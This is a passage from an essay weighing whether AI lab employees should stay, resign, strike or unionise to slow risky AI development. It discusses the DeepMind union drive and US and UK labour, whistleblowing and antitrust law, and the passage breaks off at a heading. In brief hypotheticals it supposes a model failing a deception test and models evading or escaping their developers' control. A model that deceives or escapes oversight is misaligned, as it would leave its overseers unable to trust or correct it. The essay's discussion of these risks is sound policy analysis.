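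This plan avoids the selection argument because nobody has to leave, and worried employees keep whatever influence they have. The lab still loses some of its lead, but only until it resumes work. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead will be under a month, a two-month pause would use it up, though a lead that short would not have left time for much safety work under plan C either. A lab six months ahead would have more to lose but could also pause for longer before losing its lead.

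Irving also disputes Alexander's game theory, arguing that it is not always easier to persuade a company to promise to pause if others do than to persuade it to pause now. A company that makes the conditional promise later has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies tend not to do.

His own plan has a milder form of the same problem, because the lab must judge whether rivals have joined the pause before it decides to resume. Managers under commercial pressure would be tempted to conclude quickly that none had. The lab could reduce the temptation by announcing in advance how long it would wait and what would count as a pause by a rival.

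### What insiders can influence

A safety-minded employee who stays at a lab can improve its everyday practice and may be present when it makes a decisive choice, such as whether to release a dangerous model. This argument for staying depends on managers listening to such employees and on those employees being willing to object when it matters.

Some jobs at AI labs offer a good deal of influence. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his move from a grant-making organisation, where he had led research on the risks of advanced AI, to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that sets out how it should behave. Someone in that job can directly affect what millions of people use. An engineer who makes training runs faster has a much weaker claim to be changing the lab from inside.

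Working inside one company can also influence others. IT之家 reports that Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's pace as part of a "race to the top", in which the leading developer's safety advances eventually spread to the rest. CA23 agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Zarkesh praises the company's published research and its work on regulation, but thinks the race to the top has failed because Anthropic talks too little with its peers. He complains that Amodei devoted only one sentence of an essay to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI, and says it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence.

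People who stay to be present for a decisive choice need to recognise it when it arrives, and Zarkesh's history of Anthropic suggests that they might not. He writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause capabilities progress unilaterally under certain conditions. An employee could have accepted each of these changes as a small adjustment, without any of them seeming decisive. As a precaution, employees can write down in advance which decisions would make them refuse, and show the list to someone outside the company.

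Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Insiders who wanted a more careful company could reasonably count these as successes. But the delay came after Jacob Coxon's resignation and weeks of public criticism, so it is hard to tell how much credit the people who stayed deserve.

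### Why staff avoid public stands

Staying would do more to inform the public if those who stayed also said they wanted the race to stop. In 2025, lab employees debated online whether safety researchers should say so, and several explained why they would not.

One OpenAI employee took the long-term danger seriously but felt good about speeding up capabilities at the company, and opposed a pause because it would deprive people of useful technology. The employee also feared that computing power would build up during a ban, causing progress to jump when it ended. Others thought a ban might be good in theory but had no realistic chance, and preferred to press for smaller measures.

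Another reason was that a public statement would probably achieve nothing or backfire. If colleagues noticed it and resented the trouble it caused, its author would lose influence inside the lab. One participant doubted that even fifty employees, out of thousands, would call for a halt, and did not see what a handful of little-known researchers could add when Geoffrey Hinton had already said it.

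A safety researcher at Google DeepMind described a more practical constraint. Large companies let employees give interviews if they trust them to avoid embarrassing headlines, and their communications departments often insist on the right to edit podcasts. An employee who causes trouble may lose permission to speak, and may be fired for speaking anyway. The researcher considered this normal corporate behaviour and worth accepting, but acknowledged that listeners might get the wrong impression. Even Carlsmith, who was speaking only for himself, showed his post to communications staff at his old and new employers before publishing it.

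Critics in the discussion replied that silence misleads people. Politicians look to the labs for signs of alarm, and if they see none, they may conclude that the scientists have things under control. The critics said a researcher could remark in passing, during an interview about technical work, that the world would be better off stopping, without campaigning for it. They thought that even a dozen respected people at one lab could make such views easier for others to express. If a lab forbade even a passing remark, they argued, its safety researchers were helping to reassure the public about something the researchers themselves feared, and should consider leaving.

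The critics' case looks stronger now than it did in 2025. Many lab employees have since signed the July 2026 letter, although its request was much milder than a halt. Losing influence is still a reasonable concern, but only for employees whose managers listen to them.

### Resigning alone and stopping together

Alexander's argument is about companies that stop and individuals who quit. His reasons for staying apply differently to employees who stop work together and intend to return.

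| Argument for staying | One person resigns | Staff at one lab stop work | Staff at all leading labs stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Applies, especially in small safety teams | Applies only if the lab dismisses strikers or they decide not to return | The same |
| Competition | Hardly applies, unless the person is very hard to replace | Applies if the lab is more careful than its rivals | Applies only to developers outside the stoppage |
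| Influence | Applies, since the person gives up their position | Applies only in part, since strikers may lose their managers' trust but can still bargain | The same |

Selection could still be a problem during a stoppage if only the most worried people joined. Only their less worried colleagues would be working at the lab until they returned, and managers would know whom to leave out of sensitive decisions afterwards. Strikers could limit the immediate danger by maintaining emergency cover for monitoring and security. The stoppage would be even safer if many capabilities staff joined, because there would be less new work to monitor.

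The competition argument is strongest against a strike at a single careful lab. Staff there could ask for Irving's conditional pause to limit how much of the lab's lead they risk, or wait until people at other labs were ready to join them. In the 2025 discussion, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless, but thought their own work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence. If large numbers of people at other labs had felt the same way, the researcher would probably have quit.

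For researchers like this one, the case for staying depends on a guess about what people at other companies would do. This researcher doubted that any sizeable group elsewhere was reasoning the same way. A conditional pledge would be an easy way to find out. It would need signatures from people at the less careful labs in particular, since those labs would otherwise take the lead. After resigning from Anthropic, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company, including employees of other labs, and they changed his mind about its competitors. People who still work at Anthropic could have the same conversations without resigning.

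## The case for organising and bargaining for a right to refuse

A conditional pledge can show researchers how many colleagues would stop work with them. After that, somebody has to negotiate with the company, pay the lawyers and keep staff united when managers call them in one at a time. Trade unions already do this. The third view is that safety-minded staff should keep their jobs, join a union and bargain for a right to refuse particular tasks.

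Scott Alexander, who opposes resigning, published a post in November 2026 titled "AI Company Employees Should Unionize". Unionizing fits his case for staying. Careful people who stay at the leading labs need some way to influence their employers, and a manager can ignore one worried engineer more easily than several hundred.

### What a union would add

A forum post, *Unions for AI safety*, argues that workers organised across companies and countries could coordinate slowdowns or strikes at several labs at once, which would largely remove the competition problem. The post also credits unions with a good safety record in other fields, partly because they protect employees who report hazards.

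Much of that record concerns dangers to the workers themselves, such as bad air in a mine. One commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* pointed out that workers act much less often on harms that do not directly affect their work, such as air pollution. The commenter also expected safety-minded people to gather at the most careful company, which would leave unions weakest at the labs that most needed them.

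Another post, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, assumes that a company is less likely to sacrifice safety for profit if its whole workforce has a say. One commenter questioned whether workers would care about safety as much as management does. Opinion at the labs is mixed, and the OpenAI employee who felt good about speeding up capabilities would have the same vote in a union as a colleague who wanted to halt training.

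A union's threat of a short strike is more believable than a threat of mass resignation. A participant in *What if AI safety employees unionised* could hardly imagine a large fraction of lab staff giving up their unvested shares, which they receive only if they stay. Managers can reach the same conclusion, so they have little reason to believe a threat to resign. A short strike costs each striker some pay, but it puts their shares at risk only if the company dismisses or replaces them.

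### Pay before safety

The usual worry is that a union would put its members' pay and jobs before everyone else's safety. Two appeals by Google employees offer a rough test. More than 600 signed a letter against the company's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The same year, about seven times as many, more than 4,500, signed a request for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*.

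The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since attacking an employer's military business probably feels riskier than asking it not to fire people. Still, a union of all Google's staff would probably spend more effort on jobs than on ethics. The company could offer a pay rise in exchange for dropping an ethics clause, and most members might accept.

Job security can also help safety. Employees who are hard to fire are freer to report a failed test or contradict a manager. A union that won only protection against arbitrary dismissal would make dissent less risky, even if most of its members never thought about human extinction.

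Another risk is that recruiters would filter out safety-minded people if they became known for slowing companies down, as the commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* feared. In the US, a company may not reject applicants because they support a union, but no federal labour law prevents it from rejecting them because they want AI development to slow down.

Only 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to unions, against 10% in other industries, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). High pay and share options help explain the gap. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka et al., 2025) describes how mass layoffs and algorithmic surveillance have undermined the technology industry's image as a generous meritocracy. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* also cites AI and the government's immigration enforcement as reasons for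 organising. Most of these grievances are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### The drive at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to unionise a frontier lab began with a dispute over how its AI could be used. In February 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. Staff at DeepMind's London office started organising in response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. They objected in particular to Google's agreements with the American and Israeli militaries.

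Only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) took part in the vote that made headlines in May 2026, so it was narrower than many of those headlines implied. Of those who voted, 98% backed a request for recognition, which entitles a union to bargain for a group of workers. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal* cites a Guardian report that they voted in April. AInauten's *Google DeepMind in talks with UK unions amid staff concern* puts their number at several hundred. If that meant 300 people, a little under 30% of a workforce of 1,000 voted in favour. Google could therefore accurately say that its staff had not yet voted to unionise.

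On 5 May the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly. Nolan lists what the staff wanted:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military
- the return of the abandoned pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

The CWU also described a wider campaign that would include "research strikes", a form of selective refusal in which employees would abstain from work on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

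The unions had given Google ten working days to reply. On the tenth, 19 May, Google rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the offer opened a 20-working-day negotiation period, which the parties could extend.

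The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and listened both to employees who wanted a union and those who did not. On 12 November, nearly six months after Google's reply, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot.

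As of 1 December the ballot had not taken place. Steinhorn reported that the union would win if more employees voted for it than against, though the organisers hoped that over half the office would vote. The Committee may first have to settle who is eligible. In another case involving the CWU's technology branch, staff of the Wikimedia Foundation and their formal employer could not agree whether the union should represent managers. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) records that this question alone required a hearing and about three more weeks for a decision.

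Sources differ on the size of the DeepMind group. Nolan gives around 1,000, the CWU over 1,000, and Bot Mutiny roughly 1,000 in "product-focused roles". Steinhorn gives 1,200, but uses the same number for the whole London office. The most likely explanation is that the unions applied to represent about 1,000 of some 1,200 employees. If the group is limited to product roles, it may leave out some of the researchers who worry most about future models.

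Sofia Liguori, a researcher who supported the drive, resigned before its result because she believed that DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated killing. She then published her employment contract, which barred her for life from disparaging the company. Her resignation seems to have helped the people who stayed. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend such clauses, and that the publicity may have made it more cautious with the organisers.

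Organising may also get easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces. The DeepMind organisers hope that staff of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy their approach. One organiser told Steinhorn that some Anthropic employees were already interested, in some cases because they feared the company's governance would concentrate power.

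### What Google would have to discuss

Winning the ballot would not oblige Google to negotiate about weapons. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, the employer has to bargain only about pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to cover more. A Google spokesperson used nearly the same words in AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, and DeepMind's managers have since argued that bargaining cannot cover which contracts or technologies employees work on.

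The managers are largely right about compulsory bargaining, but Google could still agree to discuss more, and the union could press it to do so by threatening a strike, which British unions can call without being recognised. The DeepMind staff's leverage therefore depends less on the ballot than on how many of them would actually stop work, though a large majority in the ballot would make the threat more believable.

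American unions have a legal right to bargain over a wider range of subjects. Once a majority chooses a union, the employer must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". A rule that employees may decline certain assignments without punishment would probably qualify, because it concerns what employees must do to keep their jobs. A demand to cancel a customer's contract probably would not qualify. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over its decision to end an unprofitable contract, though it did have to bargain over the effects on employees.

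A bargained right can also protect someone who uses it alone. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to take out a lorry because he believed its brakes were faulty. His union's contract allowed drivers to refuse unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court ruled that by honestly and reasonably invoking the contract, he was acting together with the colleagues who had negotiated it, even though he refused alone. A researcher with a similar clause would be far better protected than one relying on conscience.

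Such a clause would still not stop a project if enough other people were willing to do the work. Suppose 40 engineers have the skills for a surveillance contract that needs 15 of them. The company can easily staff it if 10 refuse, but if 30 refuse, it would have to hire or retrain people first. The right gives workers leverage only when many of them exercise it and, like any selective refusal, it works best against a particular use of the technology.

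### American law and danger to other people

Most American lab employees have no union, but they have some right to act together. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who join in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection", even if they haven't held a ballot or given notice. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld the reinstatement of seven workers fired for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

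Those workers were cold themselves, and protection is much less certain when employees act because a product endangers other people. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that workers could seek better conditions through politics and public appeals, but said that at some point the connection with their interests as employees becomes too weak for the Act to protect them. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, applied that limit in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004). Two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, and the Board found their call unprotected because they were concerned about the residents rather than their own working conditions.

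Researchers who walk out solely because a model might kill people outside the company are in a position uncomfortably similar to that of those nurses. They could argue that a catastrophe would kill them too, but this would probably fail because they would face that danger as members of the public rather than as employees.

Researchers have a stronger case when their own work is part of the dispute. Evaluators might object that managers make them approve models after rushed tests, or punish them for reporting bad results. Engineers might want a written right to decline dangerous assignments. These are complaints about duties, workload and discipline, and they can be sincere even when the underlying motive is public safety.

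Employers can also lawfully fire staff for some public statements. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television technicians handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. Their union was in dispute with the station over a contract renewal, but the leaflets did not mention it. The Supreme Court held that the station could fire the technicians for disloyalty. Researchers who call their employer's model dangerous would therefore be wise to explain in the same statement what they are asking for as employees.

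The Act does not protect supervisors. It defines them as people with authority to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or with similar powers, who use independent judgment in doing so. The definition depends on duties rather than job titles, so a team lead who assigns tasks to four people may be unprotected even if a celebrated scientist who works alone is protected. The courts also exclude managers who formulate company policy. A lab could therefore lawfully fire a research lead, often the person colleagues look to first, for joining a walkout in which the rest of the team was protected.

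Partial refusals carry the greatest legal risk for American researchers. Employees may stop all work, but the National Labor Relations Board has long held that they may not pick which tasks to do while still being paid. A group that refused to work on one model but carried on with everything else would usually lose its legal protection, unless a contract allowed the refusal. Repeated short stoppages can also lose protection. American law therefore protects selective refusal less than a full walkout, even though selective refusal does the employer less damage. For this reason, the "research strikes" planned in London would be a poor model for Google's staff in California.

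Even protected strikers take a risk. If the employer has not committed an unfair labour practice, it may hire permanent replacements and put the strikers on a list for later vacancies. Employees who are fired illegally have to go through the Board, and it can take years to win reinstatement and back pay. The risk also depends on who controls the Board. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* reports that a Republican-led Board has regained the quorum it needs to decide cases and may reconsider several precedents. Student workers at Stanford withdrew a union petition as a 2016 ruling in favour of student workers came under threat. AI researchers with an untested claim might also prefer not to bring it before this Board, which could reject it.

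### What counts as a trade dispute in Britain

In Britain, workers who strike usually break their contracts, and without statutory immunity a union that organises them would be liable for the employer's losses. The immunity covers action taken to further a trade dispute, which the 1992 Act defines as a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to listed employment matters, including terms and conditions, duties, discipline and the allocation of work.

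The courts have considered a strike over who would receive a product. In 1977, the union at the BBC threatened to stop the FA Cup final from being broadcast to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal blocked the action because the dispute was not about employment. Lord Denning suggested that the union might have succeeded if it had first asked for a contract term releasing staff from such broadcasts.

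DeepMind's organisers could follow that suggestion by making the right to refuse their main demand, though this might not work. In *Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers' Federation* (1982), Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute simply by insisting that the employer write its demand into workers' contracts. A judge would ask what the dispute was mainly about. If the union's leaflets concentrated on Gaza and mentioned employees' duties only in the last line, Google would have a good case that this was not a trade dispute.

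Two disputes in schools are more encouraging. In 1993, the Court of Appeal allowed teachers to boycott national curriculum tests because the dispute was mainly about their workload, although many also disliked the tests. Ten years later, the House of Lords allowed teachers to refuse to teach a disruptive pupil because the dispute was over whether their employer could require them to teach the pupil. An engineer who says an employer cannot require them to build a product is making a similar claim, while one who says the employer must not sell it is closer to the BBC staff.

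British law also protects selective refusal, provided that the union has balloted its members on action short of a strike and given the employer notice. However, an employer that tells employees in advance that it will not accept partial work can withhold all their pay, even if they do most of their jobs.

Workers in Britain also have a protection that does not depend on a union. An employer may not dismiss employees for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves or "other persons" from danger that they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef walked out after refusing to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public. This might help an engineer who refused to release a model that was already escaping its controls, but it would be little use to one who refused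 to work on a training run that might lead to catastrophe in three years, because that danger is not imminent.

### One walkout in two countries

A hypothetical lab has 100 researchers in San Francisco and 100 in London. A model has failed an internal test for deception, and managers intend to train a stronger one anyway. The researchers in both cities walk out for a day. The lab recognises no union, but 30 of the London staff belong to the Communication Workers Union (CWU). The researchers' legal position depends on what they demand and, in London, on whether the union has held a ballot.

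| Demand | San Francisco | London, no ballot | London, after a valid ballot and notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to refuse work on models that fail safety tests | Probably protected | Unprotected | Probably protected |
| Cancellation of the training run | Doubtful, unless tied to the staff's own working conditions | Unprotected | Doubtful |
| An international pause | Probably unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |

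If the San Francisco researchers demand a right to refuse, they can leave their desks an hour after learning of the failed test. The lab can deduct a day's pay but should not fire researchers who are not supervisors. Any team leads who qualify as supervisors do not have this protection.

The London researchers cannot lawfully move so fast. If they walk out the same afternoon without the union's backing, their action is unofficial, and with narrow exceptions anyone the lab dismisses cannot claim unfair dismissal. For the researchers to be protected, the CWU must ballot the members it wants to call out and then give ten days' notice, by which time the training run may have started. Once the union has done this, dismissing someone for joining the walkout would automatically be unfair.

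If the researchers instead demand that the lab cancel the run, both groups risk a judge or the Board deciding that the dispute is really about the product. In London, the lab's lawyers could ask a court to stop the walkout before it began. US federal courts have very little power to do this, even when strikers have political motives. The Supreme Court confirmed that in 1982, in a case about dockworkers who refused to load goods for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. Even without an injunction, the San Francisco staff could lose their jobs the day after they walked out.

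If both groups stay at their desks and refuse only to work on the new model, the British staff are probably protected, as long as they have balloted for action short of a strike and their demand is about their duties. They may still go unpaid. The American staff have probably lost the protection they would have had by walking out. An organiser coordinating the two offices would do best to plan a full stoppage, schedule it around the British ballot, and ask for the same written right to refuse in both places.

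### Whistleblowing in California

Some researchers may want to report a danger without stopping work. In a 2024 letter quoted by The Hill, current and former AI company employees complained that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow because they "focus on illegal activity" while many AI risks were not yet regulated. California partly fixed this with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

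The Act prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by doing one of several things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

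These protections have two large gaps for employees who want to refuse work. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an evaluator would usually qualify and an engineer who speeds up training might not. They also apply only to reports to officials and managers, so they would not cover public statements such as Jacob Coxon's post.

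The Act also does not create a right to stop work, but an older section of California's Labor Code protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. The Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it, so if managers ordered a release that clearly violated the framework, an employee who refused to help could argue that the order was illegal. This argument is untested, but it gives staff a reason to care about the exact wording of safety policies, because a vague promise to act responsibly would give them almost no legal basis for refusing.

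### When a joint refusal raises antitrust questions

American antitrust law generally forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a strike across several labs would restrict the production of AI models, but employees have an exemption. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour is not an article of commerce, and later statutes and rulings allow unions to strike in their own interest as long as they do not combine with non-labour groups. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore coordinate a strike over their working conditions, even though their employers could not agree to suspend production together.

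The exemption does not cover all workers. In September 1983, about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants for a fee set by the city, refused to take new cases until it paid more. The city gave in that month. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. The lawyers were independent businesspeople, not city employees. They argued that they were also protecting their clients' constitutional right to a proper defence, but the Court did not accept this as an excuse, because the lawyers stood to gain financially.

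Abu Baker's proposed strike would include independent researchers as well as lab staff. Contractors, consultants and start-up founders who joined might not share the employees' exemption. They would have a better defence than the lawyers if they asked for no money. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by organisers who wanted racial equality rather than commercial advantage. Participants who sold services to a rival lab, or owned shares in one, would find it harder to rely on that case.

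The danger increases when company leaders become involved. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The suit targets companies, not strikers, and public statements alone are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. But if a strike ended with the four chief executives jointly promising to delay their next models, that promise would be much closer to an agreement, and the employees' exemption would not cover it.

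Strikers can reduce this risk through the terms they ask for. Each workforce could demand that its own lab adopt a right to refuse, accept an outside audit, or pause for a fixed period whatever its competitors do. Geoffrey Irving's plan has an advantage here because a company that decides alone to pause has made no agreement with a rival. A promise to stop only if the others stop better protects a lab from losing the race, but it is more likely to look like collusion unless Congress or regulators permit it.

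## The case against deciding such questions by withholding work

Congress could permit the joint pause that antitrust law now makes risky for companies. On the fourth view, Congress and other accountable bodies should also decide whether to have a pause at all and how soldiers may use AI, rather than leaving a few thousand highly paid specialists to settle these questions by refusing to work.

### Who holds this view

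The best-known defenders of this argument were talking about military contracts. In February 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected to Anthropic's rules against using its model Claude for weapons or surveillance. He said that Congress, the president and government agencies make policy, and that letting one company add its own rules was "not democratic" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to Western governments and militaries, has written that public policy belongs to elected representatives and judges, not "unelected engineers running global businesses". Posner quotes this remark to criticise it in *How Palantir Falls Short of Responsible Corporate Conduct*. In a Washington Times column, Leamer (2026) adds that elected leaders,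 unlike private contractors, answer to voters for the use of force.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a similar position when defending his company's Pentagon deal. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* quotes him as saying that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government.

All four men were discussing companies' power, but their reasoning also applies to employees, who are unelected too. By October 2026, some people in Washington were making the complaint about employees directly. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that any deal the labs struck with the government, or with one another, would also have to satisfy their top scientists. A source close to the administration told her that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called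 the company an incredible partner.

Some activists share part of this worry. In 2018, two Google employees circulated a letter against a censored search engine for China. As Belfield records, they warned that staff who organise against one project after another "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

### Democratic authority

In a fair election every citizen has an equal say. A group that makes the government change course by harming its interests takes more than an equal say. Aitchison (2018), in *Domination and Disobedience*, traces this objection through several liberal philosophers, including John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and Peter Singer. They accept that protesters may sometimes break the law to make the majority reconsider, but not to coerce it. They were writing about unlawful protest, so part of the objection doesn't apply to a lawful strike, but a lawful strike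 can put the same pressure on a government.

A political strike is what Scott Alexander calls a symmetric weapon, since it works equally well for people who are wrong. If Congress enacted a pause, for example, researchers who wanted faster progress could stop work until it repealed the law. Most people who would support a strike for a pause would find this outrageous, just as many people objected when doctors struck against public health programmes. Aitchison makes the related point that activists who see no real difference between persuading people and imposing demands on them have no consistent objection when corporations impose theirs.

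A political strike can be a protest without imposing a policy. White's *The right to politically strike?* describes L. J. Macfarlane's distinction between protest strikes, which show how strongly people feel, and coercive strikes, which aim to force the government to change its policy. Macfarlane thought a democracy should permit at least the first kind. The legal scholar Daniel Markovits draws a similar line for civil disobedience. According to Aitchison, Markovits thinks protesters may force a democracy to reconsider a question but not to adopt their answer.

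It follows that one test for a strike is whether the strikers would go back to work if the legislature voted against them. Researchers would pass if they stopped work until Congress voted on a pause, but not if they held out for a yes vote. Abu Baker's proposed strike across the labs is somewhere in between, because its time limit makes it look like a protest but the threat of further strikes is coercive. The strikers would dictate less of the outcome if they demanded a vote by a fixed date instead of progress towards a pause.

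Aitchison thinks Markovits's limit is too strict, because getting an issue discussed may achieve little if powerful interests control what happens next. His example is climate change, where campaigners won the argument for cutting emissions long ago but the fossil fuel industry kept its influence over policy. He would allow sustained pressure when unaccountable power does serious harm and is too entrenched for reasoned argument to dislodge.

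A risk of extinction is certainly serious enough, but it is less clear whether the AI companies' power is entrenched in this sense. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group but dropped the plan after some researchers openly criticised the group. Few voters can compete with donations of that size. But OpenAI also recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, so legislators evidently managed to pressure the industry. It is hard to argue that ordinary politics has failed while it still produces laws, though someone who expects catastrophe within a year could reply that the laws are coming too slowly.

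Aitchison also wants movements that use pressure to be answerable to the people most affected. AI researchers would find this condition difficult to meet, because the group most affected is everyone, and people outside the labs have no vote to remove a strike committee.

### Declining to help

Elected officials have authority over how soldiers use weapons, but that does not entitle them to any particular engineer's labour. The surveillance laws and autonomous weapons regulations that Michael cited limit what the government may do, but they do not oblige anyone to build the technology. Leamer himself suggests that the Pentagon should turn to other American companies if Silicon Valley will not help. If those companies can do the work, the engineers' refusal has not overruled elected officials.

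McLeod and Tanyi give a more general version of this reply in *Liberalism and the Right to Strike*. They answer the charge that strikers use the public as a mere means to their own ends. People already work as a means to an end, usually to earn a living, and McLeod and Tanyi see nothing worse in withdrawing that labour for a similar purpose, unless workers have a separate duty to serve others. They limit this reply to strikes that do not threaten life or limb. They also see striking as partly a moral protest, through which people exercise their sense of justice, and think the right to strike may be one of a liberal society's basic liberties.

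The reply is weaker the harder the refusers are to replace. Aitchison distinguishes deterrence, which makes a choice less attractive, from force, which removes the choice. An ordinary strike deters, because the employer or government can choose to bear the losses. But if the only fifty people able to build a system all decline, the government cannot have it for some years, however much it pays. Although each of the fifty is only declining to help, together they have something close to a veto.

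In *The Right to Strike* (2018), the political theorist Alex Gourevitch defends strikes while accepting that they are more than refusals to work, since the worst-off workers often need coercive tactics, such as mass pickets and sit-downs, to have a reasonable chance of winning. He justifies these tactics as resistance to oppression, which he blames partly on laws that protect employers' economic liberties. This justification fits a warehouse worker far better than a researcher with a pay package worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Umbers, in *Workplace Domination and Labor Unions*, similarly defends industrial action because it protects workers from domination by their employers. Both arguments support an employee's right to refuse an assignment, even if the employee is well paid, when a manager orders them to build something they think monstrous, but neither gives employees authority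 over national policy.

### Nobody elected the managers

In the 1970s, the local community opposed a luxury complex planned for bushland in Sydney, and members of the New South Wales Builders Labourers Federation refused to build it. The labour lawyer Tonia Novitz, whom White quotes, points out that before the labourers stepped in, builders looking for profit had decided how to develop the city, without any democratic procedure.

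No electorate has chosen to build superintelligence, so when a lab's staff refuse to train the next frontier model, they override an executive's decision rather than the voters'. The democratic objection is therefore weaker against refusals over catastrophic risk than against attempts to keep a technology from the military, because in the military case an elected government has at least decided that it wants the product.

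Managers are arguably still more accountable than strikers, because a board can dismiss a chief executive and a legislature can summon one. This is a fair objection to researchers who want to run the company, but it counts for less when they want the company to accept outside scrutiny. Staff told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers, although the company attributed its positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. If the staff are right, they used private influence to give public bodies more control.

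### What employees agreed to

Karp also makes an argument that does not depend on democracy. At the World Economic Forum in 2023, he told people who disliked Palantir's work with Western militaries, "Don't work here" (Gordon, 2023, *Palantir's CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers*). Employees accept pay in return for doing what the job requires, and on this view someone who objects to the job should give up both the job and the pay.

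McLeod and Tanyi reply that liberals take contracts seriously but still think people may sometimes break them. They also argue that employees who need a wage do not choose their contracts entirely freely. This second argument hardly applies to frontier researchers, most of whom could find other well-paid work. A stronger argument for researchers is that employment contracts are incomplete, and employers can change what the work is for after hiring people. Someone who joined Palantir knew what it sold, but many of DeepMind's staff joined while Google still had its pledge against weapons work. Anthropic likewise recruited people while it was still committed to pausing under certain conditions. Staff who refuse work that such promises ruled out are holding the company to the terms on which they joined.

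Karp's argument also allows resigning, which he recommends. It counts against strikers who knew what the job was and want to keep it. Whether they resign or strike, researchers still have some duties, such as handing over essential monitoring and keeping security information confidential. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. Refusing to work does not involve disclosing anything, and organisers would be wise to keep refusals separate from disclosures.

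### The unilateralist's curse

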